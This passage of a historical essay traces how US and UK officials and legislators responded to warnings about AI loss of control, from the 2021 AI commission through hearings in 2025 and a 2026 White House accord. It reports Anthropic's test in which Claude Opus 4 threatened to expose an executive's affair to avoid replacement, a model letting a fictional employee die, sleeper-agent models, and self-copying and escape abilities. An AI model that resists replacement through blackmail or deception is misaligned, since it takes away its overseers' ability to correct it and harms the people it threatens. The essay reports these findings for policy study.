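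The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence examined accidents in more detail. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) had a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of warfare with AI, and another on "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence of when a system works and when it fails. The commissioners wanted much more testing, both before a system entered service and during use, and better ways for operators and machines to work together. These proposals were a practical response to the problem JASON had described, that engineers could not verify neural networks the way they verify ordinary software.

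The US commission on AI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that other countries would comply. It took seriously the risk that automated systems would turn a crisis into a war, and recommended discussing this with Russia and China. It also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 went further by also requiring human involvement in the steps that inform a president's decision.

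Inside Defense found that the commission approached most of the findings in its final report "through the lens of competition with China". Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes two parts, one on defending America and the other on "Winning the technology competition". The second part took up eight of the 16 chapters, while two chapters dealt mainly with weapons risks and unreliable machines. VentureBeat reported that the commission called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment". Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, pointed out that the commission's work had been part of a drive for American leadership from the start. Congress had asked it how to advance AI for defence, so a focus on rivals was to be expected.

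Congress put several of the commission's proposals into law:

- The defence act of January 2021, which drew on the commission's earlier reports, moved the Pentagon's joint AI centre closer to the department's leaders and set up a task force to plan shared computing for researchers.
- The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. The commission had urged Congress to support chipmaking and keep the country at least two generations ahead of China.

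The 2021 act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing risks from AI. In 2018 Comstock had wanted the agency to work on AI, and Brockman had welcomed the idea. None of these provisions dealt directly with a machine that people could not stop. The commission's nuclear proposal needed a decision by the president more than an act of Congress, so its absence from these laws does not show that legislators rejected it.

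### The House of Lords and the meaning of "autonomous"

In Britain, a House of Lords committee under Lord Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Researchers had told the committee that lurid stories drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from nearer ones, including biased data and job losses. The committee largely agreed. It proposed a code of five principles, the last being that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

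The committee was sharper about weapons. The Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", a standard that hardly any foreseeable weapon would meet. A British minister could therefore truthfully say that the country had no plans for autonomous weapons, even while it developed one that the Pentagon's directive would have classed as autonomous. The Lords asked the government to align its definition with other countries' definitions, but it declined.

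A follow-up report in late 2020 warned ministers against complacency. The *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accepted the warning and noted that the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, had said much the same. *National AI Strategy*, an account by the law firm CMS, treats the follow-up report as a step towards the strategy that ministers published in September 2021.

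### Britain takes AGI "seriously"

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) contains one of the clearest statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by any government before ChatGPT. It says that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims do not match those of people, and the unforeseeable changes AGI would bring. An earlier passage says that AGI may seem like science fiction, but that concern about it is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It also says that since the 1950s people had kept promising that breakthroughs were about 20 years away.

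In the strategy, the government made two promises about these risks. The Office for AI, a small team in Whitehall, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. The government would also work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary described the second promise more loosely, as finding out which public actions could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". It gave a deadline of 12 months "and beyond", which set no fixed date for finishing the work.

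The strategy does not name who pressed for the passages on AGI. It thanks the AI Council for gathering evidence, but says the council mainly asked for a national strategy. The sources officials cited are a better clue. One was a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and by Stuart Russell, who later made *Slaughterbots*. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, had published *Future Proof*, which asked ministers to track progress in AI and hire more technical experts. The strategy promised to monitor progress and evaluate the government's expertise. The resemblance suggests that the group had some influence, but many researchers, including Brockman, had asked for similar measures.

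It is harder to tell what ministers understood. Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries signed the strategy's foreword, which is about growth, investment and making Britain a "global AI superpower" and does not mention AGI. Dorries had been in post for about a week. *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, the UK Government's press release for the launch, led with business use, foreign investment and talent. The officials who drafted the strategy had clearly heard the warning and thought it belonged in government policy. But the passages on AGI do not explain how a non-aligned machine would cause harm, so a minister could have approved them without being able to explain it either.

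The strategy gave no budget or staff numbers for either promise. It lists more than £2.3 billion of government investment in AI since 2014, for purposes such as health care, driverless vehicles and doctoral training, but names nothing specifically for controlling AGI. It also announced a research programme that was to support safety through its work on the theory of AI, again without a stated sum. The government does not seem to have announced dedicated money for the problem before ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with safety as part of its job.

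## What officials said they knew after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, officials who had never spoken about dangerous AI had to do so, and their remarks help show whether earlier warnings had reached them. An official who knew the older reports could name them or ask a question that built on them. An official who did neither may still have known them, because politicians rarely name their sources and often have only five minutes to speak.

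### The House hearing of March 2023

On 8 March 2023, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened a House subcommittee hearing with a statement and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. She later asked whether AI could "pose a danger to humanity's existence" or whether that was "just science fiction", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023).

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the US commission on AI, assured Mace that nobody was building the machines in the Terminator films, and she replied, "Not yet". Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, later told her he was not too worried about a "Terminator-style scenario". He was more concerned about companies that built AI only to maximise profit, as he thought social media firms had.

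Both witnesses took Mace's question to be about AI as films portray it. Schmidt later described a better version of the concern to Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat. He said he worried about military systems whose operators want one thing while the computer was "trained against a different set of outcomes", and society wants something else again. This is the problem of the misspecified goal, but Schmidt did not connect it with Mace's question, and Mfume's time had run out.

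Schmidt described the problem of speed more vividly, imagining a war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops it, all within a millisecond. He could not see how to build a system reliable enough to be put in charge of such a war, and called this "the ultimate threat of this technology". Wiener had made the argument about speed in 1960, and critics of Strategic Computing had applied it to nuclear war in 1984. Tim Burchett of Tennessee, who had asked about relations with China, then asked whether the Chinese had infiltrated American AI companies.

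Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the clearest sign that a legislator knew about an older report. He had chaired another subcommittee when the US commission on AI published its final report in 2021, and had invited Schmidt to testify about it. He joked that the report was so thick that it had "defended itself against the risk of being read", and asked what grade Schmidt would give the government for carrying it out. Schmidt said that about half the recommendations had been adopted, and that the largest gap was in training and hiring technical staff. Neither man mentioned the commission's advice to watch for sudden leaps towards general AI. Lynch evidently saw the report as a list of things the government should do to compete, which is a fair description of most of it.

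Mfume said the hearing had "scared the hell out of me. And I thought I knew something about AI." He taught students now and then, and said he had never heard anything like this, particularly about national security. His admission is better evidence than a prepared statement because he had nothing to gain by seeming uninformed. It suggests even a legislator interested in AI could reach 2023 without hearing arguments that Congress's own commission had published two years earlier.

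Mace ended by predicting that within five years "AI will be programming AI, and then what's next?" Good's intelligence explosion depends on that step. She had heard the warning and took it seriously enough to promise more hearings, but she did not explain how AI that programs AI would harm anyone.

### Senator Blumenthal and Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of "the effect on jobs, which is really my biggest nightmare".

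The quotation came from a blog post that Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In it, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and explained that a machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone, because it might not care about people. The senator had the exact words of Altman's warning but took them to be about unemployment.

Altman, who had written the sentence, did not correct Blumenthal's misreading of it. He talked about jobs and described GPT-4, the company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman then said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world, but did not say how.

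John Kennedy of Louisiana got a better answer by asking a more practical question. He told the witnesses to assume that some AI researchers might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would write. Altman proposed licensing the most capable systems and testing whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping from their developers' computers. Kennedy had not explained the danger himself, but his question led Altman to describe abilities that officials could test for.

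Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". He was right that the public had only recently noticed it, but a House committee had already held a hearing on AI in 2018, where OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned about machines with misspecified goals and mentioned the first GPT.

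The senators drew mainly on their experience with social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment", and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without lawmakers' attention. Members of the House subcommittee had made the same comparison in March. The comparison is useful for deciding when to regulate, because companies and users become harder to regulate once they depend on a product. But it is a poor guide to loss of control, because a social media company can change its software or switch it off whenever it chooses. A legislator who thinks mainly of social media will ask who should be held responsible, but may not ask whether anyone will still be able to stop an AI system.

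### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that he had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

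Like Reagan after *WarGames*, Biden had seen a machine cause a military disaster on screen and later signed an order on a related subject. But the film probably did not start his interest in AI. It opened in July 2023, and he had already met civil society groups in San Francisco that June to discuss AI, telling them to take as long as they needed. By the time he signed the order, his science advisers had held two meetings on AI and the cabinet had discussed it twice. Reed said the film added to a concern Biden already had.

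The submarine scene is closer to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 than to a robot revolt. The Entity makes the crew's instruments show an enemy vessel that is not there. The crew fires a torpedo, which turns around and destroys their own submarine. A viewer could learn that people can remain in charge of a weapon and still die because they trusted false data. Reed did not tell the reporters whether Biden noticed this or only saw a frightening villain.

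Biden himself spoke about a different danger, fakes made with AI. Reed said that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. The Independent's *Why Biden is so concerned about AI* reports that at the signing he described watching a fake of himself and asking, "When the hell did I say that?" Boak and O'Brien report that such fakes led him to make labelling AI-generated material a priority.

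At the signing, Vice-President Kamala Harris described meetings the administration had held "before generative AI captured global attention" (Biden, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The administration's main public statement from that period was its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, which dealt with privacy, discrimination and unsafe automated decisions. Harris could therefore fairly claim that the White House had started work on AI before ChatGPT, but that work had mostly been on harms to individuals.

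The order went further than Biden's comments. Boak and O'Brien explain that it used a law on defence production to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. Its definition of the models covered included any that could evade human control through deception. Whoever drafted that clause could describe one way people might lose control of a machine. Biden took the warning seriously and acted on it, but his published remarks do not show that he could have explained the clause. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

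### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, spoke more directly about losing control. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he warned that terrorists might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over that last risk. A discussion paper his government published at the same time described two ways it could happen. People might gradually hand important decisions to machines, or machines might actively work to increase their own influence.

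On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had worked during the war. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. The declaration mentioned the problems of controlling AI and matching it to human intentions, but set no binding limits on research. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, so Sunak did more than give a speech. He meets all four tests if the discussion paper is counted.

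Speaking in London on the first day of the summit, Harris argued that a faulty algorithm that takes away an old man's health care is an existential threat to him. That is a powerful argument for dealing with present harms, but it extends "existential" to a loss that a court or an official could reverse. People who had lost control of a superintelligence might have no later chance to put things right. Her emphasis also matched the pressure at home. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups had pushed the White House to deal with AI's "real-world harms".

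The 2021 strategy shows that British officials knew about non-aligned AGI before ChatGPT. But ministers promised money for a taskforce only in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The earlier work had probably made it easier for officials to respond, while the new products and the companies' warnings gave ministers a reason to spend money.

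### *The Matrix* and automated research in June 2025

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and told members that it showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he then defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities "and can take action without human intervention". The second half of the definition is misleading, because a missile-defence computer can act without human intervention and is nowhere near human ability.

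He next warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Within a minute, he had moved from the danger of a machine that nobody controls to the danger of one that Beijing controls. These dangers need different responses. Beating China to AGI might prevent the second, but it would not help if an American machine escaped control.

Krishnamoorthi cited an experiment as well as a film. Anthropic, the AI company, had tested whether a model would let a fictional employee die if he was planning to replace it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who was testifying, confirmed that in this case the model had let him die. Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. The commentator thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, objected that nobody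 knows how to ensure either. A law can't provide a method, but it can still help by forbidding the release of a system until its makers can show that it is safe.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a related experiment. Clark had described it in his opening statement:

1. Researchers told Anthropic's most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, to act as an assistant at an imaginary company.
2. They let it read emails which implied that the company would soon replace it with another system.
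3. Other emails revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.
4. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the executive left it in place.

Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in extreme tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior outside them. The blackmail resembles the supply computer blocking its own shutdown, except that a real program did it.

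Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to worry, because companies research such problems and publish their findings. Publishing a fault helps others study it but does not fix it. Dunn then asked whether a system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that researchers had built such systems, called "sleeper agents", and that Anthropic would need about a month to check one model for this behaviour. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

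In 2018, Dunn asked about psychopathic AIs. His question was easy to answer then, because researchers had deliberately made his example, Norman, psychopathic. By 2025 it was much harder to dismiss, because Claude had attempted blackmail without being told to.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to Good's argument. He said that programmers no longer write every rule a modern AI system follows, and that these systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". Clark answered that a system which "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" should not be designing the next one. If a fault survives from one generation to the next, each new system may also be better at hiding it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official then working for an advocacy group, said the danger would start once a system could build its successors.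 Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and added that the United States had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", could create an independent power that the whole world would have to deal with. This was the clearest challenge to the idea of a race, because if the answer was yes, it would matter less which country won. But she had spent most of her time on budget cuts and who should pay for infrastructure, so she had to request the answer in writing.

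Other members were alarmed and responded by wanting to go faster. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota thought the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad. He also worried that safety and speed conflicted. Clark compared safety features to airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. The comparison works for faults that customers notice, but less well for a year of extra testing against a rare disaster, because a rival that skips the testing can sell first.

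The forecaster Peter Wildeford, as quoted by thezvi, called this "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That is plausible if it refers to the number of members who took part, although Congressman Sherman had asked witnesses about greater-than-human intelligence in 2003. Another way to compare the hearing with earlier ones in the House is to count the members who asked aloud whether AI might endanger humanity or escape control, leaving out opening statements and questions about misuse by people.

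| House hearing | Members who asked questions | Members who asked about danger to humanity or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 12 | 1 (Veasey) |
| March 2023 | 10 | 1 (Mace) |
| June 2025 | 14 | 4 (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) |

Different committees held the three hearings, so the figures do not measure a trend across Congress. The questions did become more specific. Veasey asked in 2018 how seriously to take "doomsday-like" talk, and Mace asked whether the danger was science fiction, whereas Dunn and Moran asked about particular behaviour and a particular way of losing control.

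### A forecast that Congress had heard before

In March 2023 Mace asked whether the danger was just science fiction. In her opening statement on 17 September 2025, printed in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she said that some experts expected AGI or "the singularity" within a few years, while others thought it was decades away "if it is even possible". She still treated AGI and the singularity as the same thing.

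Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told her subcommittee that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks that would take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes, and that this length doubled every four to seven months. He cited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks. Two more doublings would bring the length to about nine hours, a full working day, in eight to 14 months. METR counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds about half the time, so reaching nine hours would not mean that a system could replace an employee. But legislators now had a number they could check later, which Sherman had not had in 2003.

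Hammond also said that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, but that shortages of computing power, data or energy might hold progress back even if machines did all the research. This is the main uncertainty in Good's argument. Hammond's first recommendation was that the government monitor the most advanced systems. Brockman had made much the same request seven years earlier, in 2018, when he asked Congress to measure progress.

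Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* argued that ten years earlier "no one in Washington would have taken you seriously" for saying AI might surpass human intelligence by 2029. The article traced the date to Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction it called a staple of Silicon Valley cocktail parties. It quoted Hammond as saying Kurzweil was "dead on".

Kurzweil had also given that date to Sherman's committee in 2003, and Congress had then passed a law that mentioned superhuman AI, so Defense One's "no one" is too strong. The article presented the forecast as new to Washington when it had been in the congressional record for 22 years. Defense One was right about the general mood, though, since the White House said in 2016 that general AI was at least decades away.

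### President Trump's guardrail and the accord of 2026

By September 2026 President Trump was discussing superintelligence in public. Axios reported that he had rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a "strong and smart" president. This resembles Harold Brown's assurance in 1980 that human judgement would catch warning computers' mistakes. Brown, however, could point to officers who had checked the radars and satellites. A president can stop a dangerous system only if somebody notices the danger, tells him in time and still has a way to switch the system off.

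On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could supply some of the information a president would need, but the accord was voluntary, so nobody could compel a company to act on the auditors' findings. Trump had heard the warning and taken a limited step in response. His remark about guardrails and the accord's terms included no explanation of how a superintelligent machine would cause harm.

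### Old warnings, new evidence and lobbying

The older warnings mostly reached these hearings through people who had worked on them. In 2023 Schmidt brought up the work of the US commission on AI. Clark had led policy at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. In June 2025 Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's joint AI centre, mentioned the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, rather than a member of Congress doing so. This makes it hard to tell what legislators had read for themselves. Lynch is an exception because he had held a hearing on the commission's report when it came out.

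New evidence is easier to identify. Nobody could have asked about the blackmail experiment before Anthropic ran it, and Mace could not have read out a statement by ChatGPT in 2018. But much of this evidence came from companies with something to gain. Krishnamoorthi had learned at an earlier meeting with Clark that Claude could guess what a person had left out of a diary. Clark also asked Congress to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. That commercial interest is a reason to examine his proposals carefully, but it does not make the results of the blackmail experiment false, and other researchers can check them by repeating it.

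Scientists without a product to sell lobbied too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he was briefing members of Congress in autumn 2026. Legislators who could not judge the technical arguments could see that someone who had helped create the technology was worried about it.

Legislators were also hearing more about AI from voters. In 2018 Barbara Comstock had said that AGI was not her constituents' main concern. In March 2023 Jimmy Gomez of California told the House subcommittee that AI was an issue "I have random people bring up to me on the streets". His own questions were about bias and civil liberties, so public interest had given him a reason to discuss AI but had not necessarily made him think about loss of control.

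No known survey from before 2022 measured what legislators understood about catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can calculate how much they learned from ChatGPT. Hearing transcripts are a partial substitute, but they overrepresent members who chose to attend and whose staff prepared good questions. They also record what members said about their own knowledge. Mfume's surprise in 2023 is more informative than a confident speech because he told the committee what he had not known.
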